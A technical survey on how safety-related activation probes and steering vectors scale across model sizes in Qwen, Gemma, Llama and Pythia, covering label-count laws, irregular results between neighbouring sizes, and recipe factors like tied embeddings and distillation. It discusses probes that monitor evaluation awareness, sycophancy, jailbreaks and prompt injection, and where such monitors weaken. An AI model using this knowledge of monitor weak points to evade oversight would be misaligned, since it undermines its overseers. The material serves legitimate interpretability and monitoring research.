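Larger models need fewer labels even though their probes have more weights to fit. The CC++ probe has 21,504 weights in the 0.5B model and 655,360 in the 72B. The clearer signal in the larger models evidently more than offsets the difficulty of fitting the extra weights.

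The label law fits less closely than the size law. Over the 70 combinations of model and label count for truth in Qwen2.5, its root-mean-square deviation is 0.030, and its largest deviation is 0.115. The constant B also varies widely between tasks, from 111 for prompt injection to 3,427 for truth on Qwen2.5, so a researcher can't use one task's value to work out how many labels another task needs.

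### What 400 labels can show

Consider the law's predictions for Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with 400 labels. The models actually have 3.09 and 7.62 billion parameters.

| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E(N) | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| D√N | 703 | 1,104 |
| Share of the distance still to cover | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Predicted error | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Predicted AUROC | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The predicted gap of 0.03 is about as large as the law's typical deviation, so two neighbouring sizes could easily come out in reverse order. This illustration comes from a different task and kind of probe, and is not a reanalysis of the evaluation-awareness results or any other irregular series.

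The predicted gap between these two models grows and then shrinks as labels are added, from 0.01 with 100 labels to 0.05 with 3,000 and 0.02 with a million. It is small at both ends because both probes are close to guessing with very few labels and close to their floors with very many. A gap of 0.02 at a million labels is still easier to see than a gap of 0.03 at 400, because the measurements at a million lie much closer to the curve.

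### Reversals inside the smooth trend

The swap between 3B and 7B does happen in this study. Wu and Wei also fitted a separate half-way point to each model, without requiring these to fall smoothly with size:

| Qwen2.5 size | Half-way point from the law | Fitted separately, CC++ | Fitted separately, last-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4,900 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,800 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 1,900 | 975 | 127 |
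| 7B | 1,200 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 890 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 600 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 400 | 243 | 15 |

For the CC++ probe, the 7B model needs more than twice as many labels as the 3B to get half-way, and the 32B needs more labels than the 14B. Fitting each model separately reverses the predicted order of the 3B and 7B at 400 labels, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.56 respectively, and cuts the typical deviation from 0.030 to 0.017. Much of what the smooth law misses is therefore real variation between the models, at least for this probe.

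The number of labels each model needs to reach a given error shows the same thing without relying on the fitted half-way points. To bring the error on truth down to 0.20, the 3B model needs about 3,100 labels, the 7B 6,200, the 14B 2,100 and the 32B 4,700. Across six tasks and four target errors, a model needs more labels than the next smaller one in ten cases. Seven of these are at the step from 3B to 7B, and they cover four of the tasks. Some of the increases are small, such as from 2,800 to 3,000 labels for sycophancy, but for jailbreaks the number rises from 23,000 to 61,000 at an error of 0.15. The seven cases are not independent evidence, because the tasks share material.

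Even with a million labels, error doesn't always fall as models get larger. For two consecutive sizes, α is −0.08, which means the larger model has the higher error. The other published figures fit only if these are the 14B and 32B models, with the error about 7% higher at 32B. A power law through all seven sizes can fit closely and still hide an increase like this.

The evaluation-awareness probe also got worse at this step, so Qwen2.5-7B may be somewhat hard to read for its size. But the pushback direction got better, and the last-token probe needs slightly fewer labels to get halfway at 7B than at 3B. So the reversal must depend partly on the task and the probe.

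### Too few labels, or the wrong kind?

A shortage of labels could plausibly explain some of the irregular results. The pushback directions came from 17 to 84 matched questions per model, and the evaluation-awareness directions came from 203 pairs of prompts. Direct evidence on whether the number of labels matters is mixed.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam on Qwen3 models with as few as one example of spam. Larger models generally did better, and their advantage was clearest with ten examples or fewer, so scarce labels don't always hide a size trend. On a task this easy, a handful of examples may be enough to make a probe much better than guessing. But when the email-trained probes were tested on text messages, the 1.7B model sometimes beat the 4B.

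*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found a much looser power law with about 400 training labels. Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems. Model size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the probes' shortfall when the difficulty ratings came from human results, and 12% when they came from language models' results. The equivalent figure for truth in Qwen2.5 is 94%. They pooled several families and specialised versions, which would produce scatter with any number of labels. Both sets of ratings had the same number of labels, so that number can't explain the gap between 40% and 12%. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that ratings based on language models are noisier.

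The coverage of labelled examples can matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by language models and measured how many were needed for half of the possible improvement. The median was 22 each for detecting high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for replies that fail to follow instructions. When the training conversations were of the same kind as the test conversations, 7 to 11 were enough for all three concepts.

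Probes for some concepts generalized better than others to kinds of examples they weren't trained on. With real conversations, a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation had an AUROC of 0.87 on other kinds. For instruction following, the AUROC was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding more examples of one kind would do little to close that gap.

High-stakes probes may also be a favourable case for comparing sizes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports average AUROCs over six test datasets of 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B. The average rises with model size, but the three models come from different families or generations.

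Wu and Wei's training and test examples were constructed in the same way, although the truth test uses types of fact that are absent from training, such as a different relation between a person and a place. The match is still far closer than in the evaluation-awareness studies, where researchers trained probes on artificial questions and tested them on ordinary prompts. More artificial questions of the same kind might not have helped in those studies, since a probe trained on fewer than 400 of the ordinary prompts did far better.

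Scarcity fits the pushback results better because the training and test questions were of the same kind, but it can't explain the jump from 3B to 7B.

### Labels that stay the same for every model

The two studies also label their examples differently. Wu and Wei label the text, so every model gets the same examples with the same labels. In the pushback study, the label depended on whether that particular model gave in, so both the number of examples and the questions they came from changed from one model size to the next.

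Even in the sycophancy task, the probe only has to detect whether a claim is false. The dataset supplies the assistant's agreement in advance, with identical wording in both examples of a pair, so the task doesn't measure whether a model gives in. The trend on this task can therefore be smooth while models' own tendency to change their answers varies irregularly with size.

Using base models probably matters less. Wu and Wei also tested the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes on truth, using the last-token probe and up to 100,000 labels. The error again fell with size, with an α of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. Chat training lowered the error at every Qwen2.5 size, to between 0.60 and 0.87 times the base model's. But the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B had a slightly higher error than the base models' curve predicts at that size. Wu and Wei didn't fit the law to chat models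 on the other five tasks.

Variation between training runs, which the three seeds don't measure, would also push models off the curve. All seven Qwen2.5 models lie within 0.012 of the curve on truth, so this variation probably has only a small effect on this measure when labels are plentiful. This argument doesn't extend to probes with few labels, where the models lie much further from the curve.

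### Reading without steering

Wu and Wei's curves predict the errors of larger models fairly well. The curves apply to monitoring and not to control, because Wu and Wei only read the models' activations and never added or removed a direction.

The concept-steering results for Qwen3, which also come from base models, are less regular. But they cover a different family and different concepts, so they can't show whether steering is less regular than probing in the same models. A direct test would use the seven Qwen2.5 models and the truth task. It would derive a direction from the same large training set at each size and measure how far steering along that direction changes the model's true-or-false answers.

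## What else changes when size changes: embeddings, context, data and chance

Across the Qwen2.5 sizes, safety probes with plenty of labels give a smooth curve, while other probes give irregular ones. An explanation based on how Alibaba built the models has to account for both. Embeddings, context length, training data and distillation all change between some sizes in the main families, but none of these changes consistently matches the irregular results. Random variation between training runs fits the pattern better, although none of the studies covered here measured its effect on steering.

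### What the developers report

The table draws on Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For the two smallest Llama models, it uses Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, and release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). Width is the length of the residual-stream vector. "Trained to" is the length of the longest training texts, in thousands of tokens, and "advertised" is the context length the developer lists. The last column covers pretraining only.

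| Model | Layers | Width | Tied | Trained to | Advertised | Tokens | Distilled or pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | yes | 32K | 32K | 18T | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | – | yes | 32K | 32K | 18T | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | – | yes | 32K | 32K | 18T | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | no | 32K | 128K | 18T | no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | – | no | 32K | 128K | 18T | no |
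| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | – | no | 32K | 128K | 18T | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 8,192 | no | 32K | 128K | 18T | no |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | – | yes | 32K | 32K | 36T | no |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | – | yes | 32K | 32K | 36T | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | – | yes | 32K | 128K | 36T | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | – | no | 32K | 128K | 36T | no |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | – | no | 32K | 128K | 36T | no |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | – | no | 32K | 128K | 36T | no |
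| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | yes | 8K | 8K | 2T | distilled |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | yes | 8K | 8K | 8T | distilled |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 4,608 | yes | 8K | 8K | 13T | no |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | ≈1,150 | likely | 32K | 32K | 2T | distilled |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | ≈2,580 | likely | 128K | 128K | 4T | distilled |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | ≈3,860 | likely | 128K | 128K | 12T | distilled |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | ≈5,400 | likely | 128K | 128K | 14T | distilled |
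| Llama-3.2-1B | – | – | yes | 128K | 128K | up to 9T | both |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | – | yes | 128K | 128K | up to 9T | both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | no | 128K | 128K | about 15T | no |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 | – | 128K | 128K | about 15T | no |

A dash marks a figure that the developers' architecture tables leave out. The three Qwen2.5 widths come from studies that used the models. The Gemma 3 widths are estimated by dividing the number of embedding parameters by the vocabulary size of about 262,000 tokens. The same division gives the exact width for every Gemma 2 model. The Gemma 3 architecture section doesn't mention tying, but it describes most elements as similar to those of the first two Gemma versions. The "no" for Llama-3.1-8B comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The Qwen2.5 token count is the size of the dataset.

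Between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, the embeddings become untied, the advertised context grows fourfold, and the number of layers falls from 36 to 28. No other step up in size in that family reduces the number of layers. In Qwen3, some of these changes happen at different steps. The advertised context grows between 1.7B and 4B, and the embeddings become untied between 4B and 8B, which have the same number of layers and attention heads. In Gemma 2, tying and context are the same at every size, but the amount of training data and the use of distillation differ.

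### How one shared matrix could matter

A model stores an input vector e for every token in its vocabulary, and it looks this vector up when it reads the token. To score a possible next token t, it compares the final residual-stream vector with an output vector. A model with tied embeddings uses the input vector again, and an untied model has a separate vector u:

tied: score of t = e_t · norm(h)

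untied: score of t = u_t · norm(h)

The main reason to tie the input and output embeddings is to save parameters. A second matrix for Qwen2.5-0.5B would need 151,643 × 896 weights, or about 136 million, which is more than a quarter of the model's nominal parameter count. In the 7B model, one matrix accounts for only about 7% of the parameters.

Sharing a matrix between the input and output embeddings could change steering in late layers. Suppose the input vector for "Paris" is (2, 1), and a steering vector built from sentences about Paris still contains it as a component. Ignoring normalisation, adding that component just before the output raises the score of "Paris" by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 in a tied model. In an untied model whose output vector for "Paris" is (1, −2), the score doesn't change, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. A real untied model may learn output vectors that resemble its input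 vectors, so the size of this effect has to be measured.

The residual stream starts as the input vector of the current token, and in a tied model that vector favours repeating the token. Later layers have to counteract this, which could change the directions available for other information.

The Qwen3 concept results don't show that steering towards a word works better in tied models, which we would expect if the first mechanism were strong. With held-out selection, the mean effect averages about 11 over the three tied models and 13 over the two untied ones, and the tied models include both the best score and the worst.

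### The step from 3B to 7B

A general effect of untying should also appear as a break between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, in the same direction for similar measures. The published results disagree about the direction:

| Measure | 3B | 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe, AUROC | 0.792 | 0.690 | worse by 0.10 |
| Pushback direction, AUROC | 0.617 | 0.778 | better by 0.16 |
| Truth probe with a million labels, error given by the fitted curve | 0.115 | 0.095 | better, with both models within 0.012 of the curve |
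| Labels the truth probe needs for an error of 0.20 | 3,100 | 6,200 | worse |
| Labels the last-token truth probe needs to get half-way | 127 | 99 | slightly better |

Researchers therefore can't predict whether a score will rise, fall or stay on its trend line just from knowing that the embeddings become untied at this step or that eight layers are lost. Untying could still contribute to individual results, since it might help one kind of direction and hurt another. But an explanation that could account for either a rise or a fall needs a reason for each case, and that reason has to come from something other than the results.

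Qwen3's 4B and 8B models allow a cleaner comparison, because they have the same depth, attention heads, advertised context and training data. Again, the measures did not all change sharply between the two sizes. Concept steering nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 13.2, but tool steering barely changed in the repeat run, from 51% to 53% over the three realistic lists. The evaluation-awareness AUROC fell by 0.02 without thinking and rose by 0.05 with it.

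Several of the largest reversals also occur where tying doesn't change:

| Case | Step | Embeddings at both sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, Pythia | 410M to 1B | untied | 0.038 to 0.022 |
| Concept steering, Qwen3 | 1.7B to 4B | tied | 17.2 to 6.9 |
| Evaluation-awareness AUROC, Gemma 2 | 2B to 9B | tied | 0.756 to 0.660 |
| Tool steering on the retail list, Qwen3 | 8B to 14B | untied | 61% to 31% |
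| Labels for a truth error of 0.20, Qwen2.5 | 14B to 32B | untied | 2,100 to 4,700 |

So untying isn't necessary for a reversal either.

Tied embeddings may have more to do with where in the network a signal is easiest to read. The evaluation-awareness probe peaked in the last layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, but about halfway through the 7B model. The best layer for the pushback direction also moved earlier, from 33 of 36 at 3B to 19 of 28 at 7B. Of the 11 models in the evaluation-awareness study, all four that peaked in the last eighth of the network have tied embeddings. But eight of the 11 have tied embeddings, so four models picked at random would all have them about 21% of the time. The best layer for the truth probe stayed in the same part of the network on both sides of the boundary.

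A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with tied embeddings and once with untied, and steer both. Untying adds parameters because it requires a second matrix, so the comparison should keep the rest of the network fixed and report both parameter counts.

### A smooth rise that tying cannot fully explain

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared model sizes within three families and considered tied embeddings as a possible cause of their result. Their method, activation patching, copies part of the residual stream from one run of a model into a run on a slightly different sentence and measures the change in the log odds between the two expected next words. Copying the whole vector at the last token after the last layer changes the log odds by exactly T, the total effect of switching sentences.

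Copying only the part that lies along one direction can have a larger effect than T, because the rest of the vector may push the answer back. If T is 4 and one direction contributes 10, the remainder contributes about −6. For a task with two possible answers, the largest effect of a single direction is approximately

maximum / T = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the vector and the direction that raises the log odds fastest. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Most of the difference between the two sentences' vectors therefore has no direct effect on the answer.

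This ratio grew with size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama. The table gives the published changes as growth per doubling of the nominal parameter count. The figures for the steps from the middle size to the largest are approximate, because each is one median change divided by another.

| Family | Step | Embeddings | Growth in maximum / T | Growth per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M to 1B | untied | 8% | 6% |
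| Pythia | 1B to 6.9B | untied | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 1.5B | tied | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 7B | tied to untied | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 32B | untied | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 3B | tied | 2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3B to 8B | tied to untied | 38% | 26% |

In Qwen2.5 and Llama, the fastest growth comes at the step where the embeddings become untied. Tanyel and Ayvaz note this limitation of their comparison, and add that the same step in Llama also goes from a pruned model to the model Meta pruned it from. Two results suggest that tying is not the whole explanation. Pythia never ties its embeddings and grows at about the same rate at both steps, and Qwen2.5 keeps growing from 7B to 32B, although both models have untied embeddings.

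The small growth between the tied sizes doesn't hold without CausalGym, a set of grammar tasks. Growth also varies across datasets. From the smallest to the largest of the three sizes, the maximum on CausalGym grew by 39% in Qwen2.5 and 74% in Llama, but on RAVEL, which tests facts about things such as cities, it grew by only 5% and 4%.

A larger maximum doesn't necessarily mean better control. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a direction to produce the desired answer. Its effect relative to T also grew by 16% to 29% from the smallest to the largest of the three sizes. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess over T came from the training objective. When they trained the direction to match T instead, its effect differed from T by a median of 3%. A study that trains steering vectors to have the largest possible effect could therefore find that the effect rises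 smoothly with size, even if the larger models don't represent the concept any more cleanly.

### Why context length might affect a short prompt

Most prompts in the steering and probing studies are far shorter than 32,000 tokens, so it isn't obvious why a longer limit should matter. One possible reason is that long-context training changes how attention handles every distance, including short ones. These models mark positions by rotating pairs of coordinates before attention compares two tokens. With d coordinates per attention head, pair i turns by

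b^(−2i/d) radians per token

where b is a constant called the base. Alibaba raised b from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when it moved Qwen2.5 from texts of 4,096 tokens to texts of 32,768. For a pair in the middle of the range, where 2i/d is one half, the angle per token falls from 0.01 to 0.001 radians. Two tokens 100 positions apart then differ by about 6° instead of 57°. Further training adapts the model to the new angles, and the long documents also change the mix of text it learns from.

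Under this mechanism, a break should appear where the training length changes, which is not always where the advertised length changes. All the open Qwen2.5 models trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The models from 7B upwards reach their advertised 128K tokens through YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention, which extend the context when the model runs. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, these methods preserve performance on short texts. The advertised context could therefore explain a difference between 3B and 7B only if the researchers' software applied such a method to one model and not the other. The same holds for Qwen3, whose models all trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens.

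Google DeepMind pretrained all four Gemma 3 sizes on 32K-token texts, then extended the three larger ones to 128K. Between 1B and 4B, the evaluation-awareness AUROC rose on one dataset and fell by about as much on another. The 1B model also lacks the image encoder that the other three share and was trained on half as many tokens as the 4B, so even a consistent change would have had several possible causes. All three Gemma 2 sizes have the same context length, yet the evaluation-awareness probe still gets worse with size in one of the two studies.

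Testing one model before and after its long-context stage would isolate that stage's effect on steering. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B come close to such a pair. Meta released the first in April 2024 without long-context support and the second in July with a 128K context window. Llama 3.1 also added support for more languages, so that change could also explain a difference in steering between the two base models.

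### Training data and distillation

The amount of training data rises with size in both Gemma families. Gemma-2-27B was trained on six and a half times as many tokens as the 2B model, and the largest Gemma 3 model on seven times as many as the smallest. This is probably not the main source of irregularity, because Pythia and Qwen3 use the same data at every size and both still have reversals.

The same training data can still change a small model much more than a large one. In one of Meta's tests, a short final stage of training on mathematics problems improved Llama 3 8B by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH set, but the gains for the 405B model were negligible. A behaviour tied to a particular kind of text could therefore become easier to steer at some sizes and not others.

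The amount of training can also change the geometry of activations in a model of fixed size. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies embedding condensation, in which the vectors for the tokens in a text come to point in nearly the same direction as they pass through the layers. In OLMo-3-7B, this condensation was strongest before training and weakened as training went on.

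Condensation could affect steering because the difference between two nearly parallel vectors is short. For two vectors of length 1, the difference has length 1 at a cosine similarity of 0.5 but only 0.14 at 0.99. A steering vector from a condensed model might therefore be short relative to the residual norm, so the same coefficient would have a weaker effect. This link is untested, because Liu and colleagues compared tokens within the same text, not the two sets of prompts used to compute a steering vector.

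Distillation changes what a model learns from each token. In ordinary pretraining, the target is the word that actually came next. In distillation, the student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities by minimising

−Σ P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

over the possible next tokens x. If the text continues with "Paris", ordinary training rewards only "Paris", whereas a teacher might assign 70% to "Paris", 20% to "Lyon" and the rest to other words.

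Distillation can improve a model's ability as much as a size increase can. Google DeepMind trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, and it averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled. In a separate test, a distilled 400M model predicted text as well as a 1B model trained from scratch. If steerability depends on a model's ability, ordering models by parameter count can put them in the wrong order.

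Gemma 2 allows a rough check of distillation's effect, since only its 2B and 9B models were distilled in pretraining. If the effect were strong, results should change abruptly between 9B and 27B. The evaluation-awareness AUROC fell by 0.074 between those sizes, but it fell by more, 0.096, between the two distilled models. In Gemma 3, every size was distilled, and tool steering on the airline list still fell by half from 12B to 27B.

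Distillation may also leave internal structure largely unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and found very similar patterns of condensation. They point out that distillation constrains a student's output probabilities but not its intermediate vectors. They studied distillation of finished models, so the result may not apply to students that learn from a teacher throughout pretraining.

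### Why the small Llama models are not independent

To make Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Meta used structured pruning to remove parts of Llama-3.1-8B in a single step and adjusted the remaining weights. It then trained the smaller networks further, using the output scores of the 8B and 70B models as targets for each token.

This makes a trend across the three sizes harder to interpret. The small models may have inherited directions from the 8B model, so an accident of that one training run could appear at all three sizes. A difference between 3B and 8B could also reflect pruning damage that later training didn't repair, rather than size. The pushback AUROC rises at both steps, but the three models aren't three separate tests of the effect of size.

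The 1B and 3B models are useful to compare because both have tied embeddings, a 128K context, the same parent, the same teachers and the same reported limit on training tokens. Yet the evaluation-awareness AUROC is 0.873 at 1B and 0.694 at 3B, and a second study found almost the same two values. The difference is 5.6 standard errors by Hanley and McNeil's formula, and it is larger than the drop between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. A large gap between neighbouring sizes can therefore arise without any of the recipe differences in the table. The remaining possible explanations are size itself, the particular parts that pruning removed, and chance in the later training.

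### Chance in training

A seed is the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Models trained from two different seeds may be equally accurate but store the same concept along different directions.

PolyPythias compared accuracy and individual answers across ten runs per size, but it didn't measure steering, so it can't show how much a steering effect varies between seeds.

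The published results do allow an estimate of how large that variation would have to be. The six evaluation-awareness scores in Qwen2.5 have a standard deviation of 0.042. The choice of test prompts accounts for about 0.024. If size and recipe had no effect, variation between training runs would have to supply the rest:

√(0.042² − 0.024²) ≈ 0.034

The figure is rough, since it comes from only six models, but not implausible. The truth probe, trained on a million labels, stayed within 0.012 of its curve, so chance would have to affect the evaluation-awareness direction several times as much. That could happen, because a fixed direction from artificial questions can't adapt to where a particular run stores the information, as a probe with many labels can.

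If chance caused the irregularities, we would expect different measures to break from trend at different sizes and in different directions, as they do between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. We would expect the same if recipe differences affected each measure differently. With only one released model per size, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Liu and colleagues ran part of the necessary experiment. They pretrained four models similar to GPT-2 on 1 billion tokens each, varying only the MLP width and keeping the number of layers, residual stream width, data and training settings the same. For each layer they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a text, then calculated the rank correlation between this average and the layer number. Larger models showed less condensation, as they do in released families such as Qwen3.

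The design removes most of the differences in the recipe table. It also keeps the residual stream at the same width, which makes the lengths of steering vectors easier to compare. But the paper reports no repeat runs for this test, and four models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Each model also had only about 1,900 training updates, far fewer than a normal released model. The test measures geometry and doesn't involve any steering.

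A fuller version would train four sizes on one recipe with five seeds each, for 20 runs in total. A second set of 20 would change only whether the embeddings are tied, a third would add a teacher, and a fourth would trade depth for width at the same parameter count. Testing the effect of long context needs no new pretraining, since the researchers could train the first 20 models further on longer texts and test each model before and after. If two factors seemed to matter, further runs could combine them.

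Five seeds would be enough for the larger effects. If single models vary with a standard deviation of 0.042, as the Qwen2.5 scores do, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is

0.042 × √(2/n)

for n seeds per size. A gap of 0.10 is 1.7 standard errors with one seed and 3.8 with five. A gap of 0.05 is only 1.9 with five seeds, and would need about ten.

The tests would have to suit small models, which may not refuse requests or recognise evaluations at all. Concept steering and truth probes are therefore better choices than tests of refusal or evaluation recognition, with the layer and strength for each run selected on held-out data.

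Two tests that need less compute could come first. Liu and colleagues continued training Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B with and without an added penalty that spreads token vectors apart, using three seeds for each version. Steering both versions would show whether the spread of token vectors affects steerability when model size stays fixed. Researchers could also steer the existing PolyPythias models with the concept pairs already used on Pythia. If steerability varied as much among the ten runs at 410M as it does between the single 410M and 1B models, chance would be enough to explain the dip at 1B.

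## Whether steerability can be forecast

Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurate a safety probe will be on a larger model from the smaller models in its family. For steering, they have successfully forecast which concepts in a given model will respond and which other behaviours will change along with the intended one, but not whether a 14B model will respond more than an 8B one. They can't infer this from a forecast of probe accuracy either, because probing and steering tend to work best along different directions.

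### From smaller models to a larger one

Wu and Wei tested their size law by extrapolation. They fitted the power law for probe error to the three or more smallest models in a family, then recorded its prediction for the next size before measuring that model. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, which allows four predictions for each combination of task and kind of probe. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have four sizes each, which allows one. With six tasks and two kinds of probe, that makes 72 predictions, 48 of them for Qwen2.5.

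With the largest number of labels, the predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, roughly what someone would draw by eye, was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Fitting more model sizes improved the predictions. In Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 when it used six.

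A tolerance of 0.02 is fairly loose, because neighbouring sizes often differ by less. On the truth task, the fitted Qwen2.5 curve falls by only 0.013 from 7B to 14B and by another 0.013 from 14B to 32B. Someone who repeated the previous model's error as their forecast would also be within 0.02 of the curve.

For this reason, Wu and Wei also counted how many predictions were within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were this close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for repeating the previous size's error. The gap of 24 percentage points has a 95% interval from 8 to 39, so the law is more accurate than repeating the previous value.

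The advantage is clearer over longer distances. In another test, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had to predict all four larger ones, on 11 combinations of task and probe:

| Model predicted | Size law within 0.02 | Repeating the 3B result within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

At 7B, the law's forecast was no more accurate than repeating the 3B result. Several other Qwen2.5 measures also jump or fall between 3B and 7B.

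The forecasts were worse with fewer labels. Over whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, only 47% of predictions for the next size were off by 0.02 or less. The Qwen2.5 forecasts also weren't fully blind, because Wu and Wei used all seven sizes to choose the form of the label law.

Forecasts were also inaccurate when the new model differed in more than size. Laws fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models predicted too high an error for the chat versions in all 56 combinations of size and label count, by 0.084 on average. Fitting the size law to the smaller chat models instead brought all four predictions for the next size within 0.02 of the actual error.

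Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a forecast based on size could use either their total or their active parameter count. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had an error of 0.044, between the 0.028 its family's curve gives for its total count and the 0.089 it gives for its active count. The amount of training also matters, as the error for OLMo-3-7B fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released model with no change in size.

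Even imperfect forecasts can help with decisions. Wu and Wei looked at 45 cases where a team could reach a target error either by collecting more labels or by moving to a larger model, and one option cost at least twice as much as the other. Following the laws led to the cheaper option in 33 cases, compared with 26 for the best of the simpler rules, which was to move to a larger model once the current learning curve flattens.

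### The same test on steering results

The steering studies described so far don't include a test like this. The refusal curve for Llama 2 used all three of its data points in the fit, so none was left to predict. (The evaluation-awareness power law, a probe result, did face new families and failed to hold in Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2.)

The published steering results allow a rough check, in hindsight, of whether steerability can be forecast. The largest model's result in each family can be predicted from the smaller models by repeating the result for the nearest size, averaging the results for all the smaller sizes, or extending a straight line fitted to those results against the logarithm of size. For the realistic tool lists, the check uses the repeat run, which has only two smaller sizes in each family.

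| Result to predict | Nearest size | Mean of smaller sizes | Straight line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, Pythia-6.9B | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Concept steering, Qwen3-14B | 13.2 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| Tools, artificial list, Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 53% | 87% | 78% |
| Tools, artificial list, Qwen3-14B | 77% | 66% | 86% | 78% |
| Tools, realistic lists, Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 40% | 61% | 36% |
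| Tools, realistic lists, Qwen3-14B | 53% | 52% | 55% | 39% |

Using the nearest size's result as the forecast was the most accurate method in three cases, the mean in two and the line in one. For Qwen3-14B on the realistic lists, all three methods gave forecasts at least 13 points too high. On the artificial list, both line forecasts exceeded 79%, the highest value possible given the tools' shared first words.

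Six results from three families are too few to show which rule is best. But in five of the six, the line's prediction had a larger error than the prediction from the nearest size, which suggests that an apparent trend among the smaller models isn't enough reason to extend it.

### From cheap measurements to a steering effect

If the model already exists, a researcher can guess which concepts will steer well from a measurement that takes little compute. The best-tested measure is A_lin, the share of prompts whose correct answer ranks first when the model's output step is applied at an earlier layer. It takes only one pass through the model per prompt.

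*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared each concept's peak A_lin with its largest steering effect, ΔP, in five models. The rank correlations range from 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this is easy to achieve, because concepts that never become readable to the output step also barely steer, and a cluster of such concepts near zero raises the correlation. The last two columns leave them out:

| Model | All concepts | Peak A_lin above 0.1 | Concepts left |
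|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

A_lin still ranks the readable concepts well in three models, but in the other two it mostly separates concepts that steer from concepts that don't. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, plant versus animal has a higher A_lin than solid versus liquid (0.49 compared with 0.21) but a smaller ΔP (0.04 compared with 0.15). With nine concepts, a correlation of 0.50 or stronger would appear by chance about 17% of the time.

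Some steering failures have an identifiable cause. Passing the steering vector through the model's output step shows which words it promotes. For even versus odd numbers in Gemma-2-2B, the target word ranked about 15,000th out of roughly 256,000, so the vector mostly promoted other words. Steering can also fail when the target word is already likely, because its probability has little room to rise.

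A_lin is also useful for choosing a layer. On sequences such as the days of the week, steering Gemma-2-2B at the layer with the highest A_lin raised the target's probability by 0.35, the largest increase at any layer. Steering at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate raised it by only 0.004.

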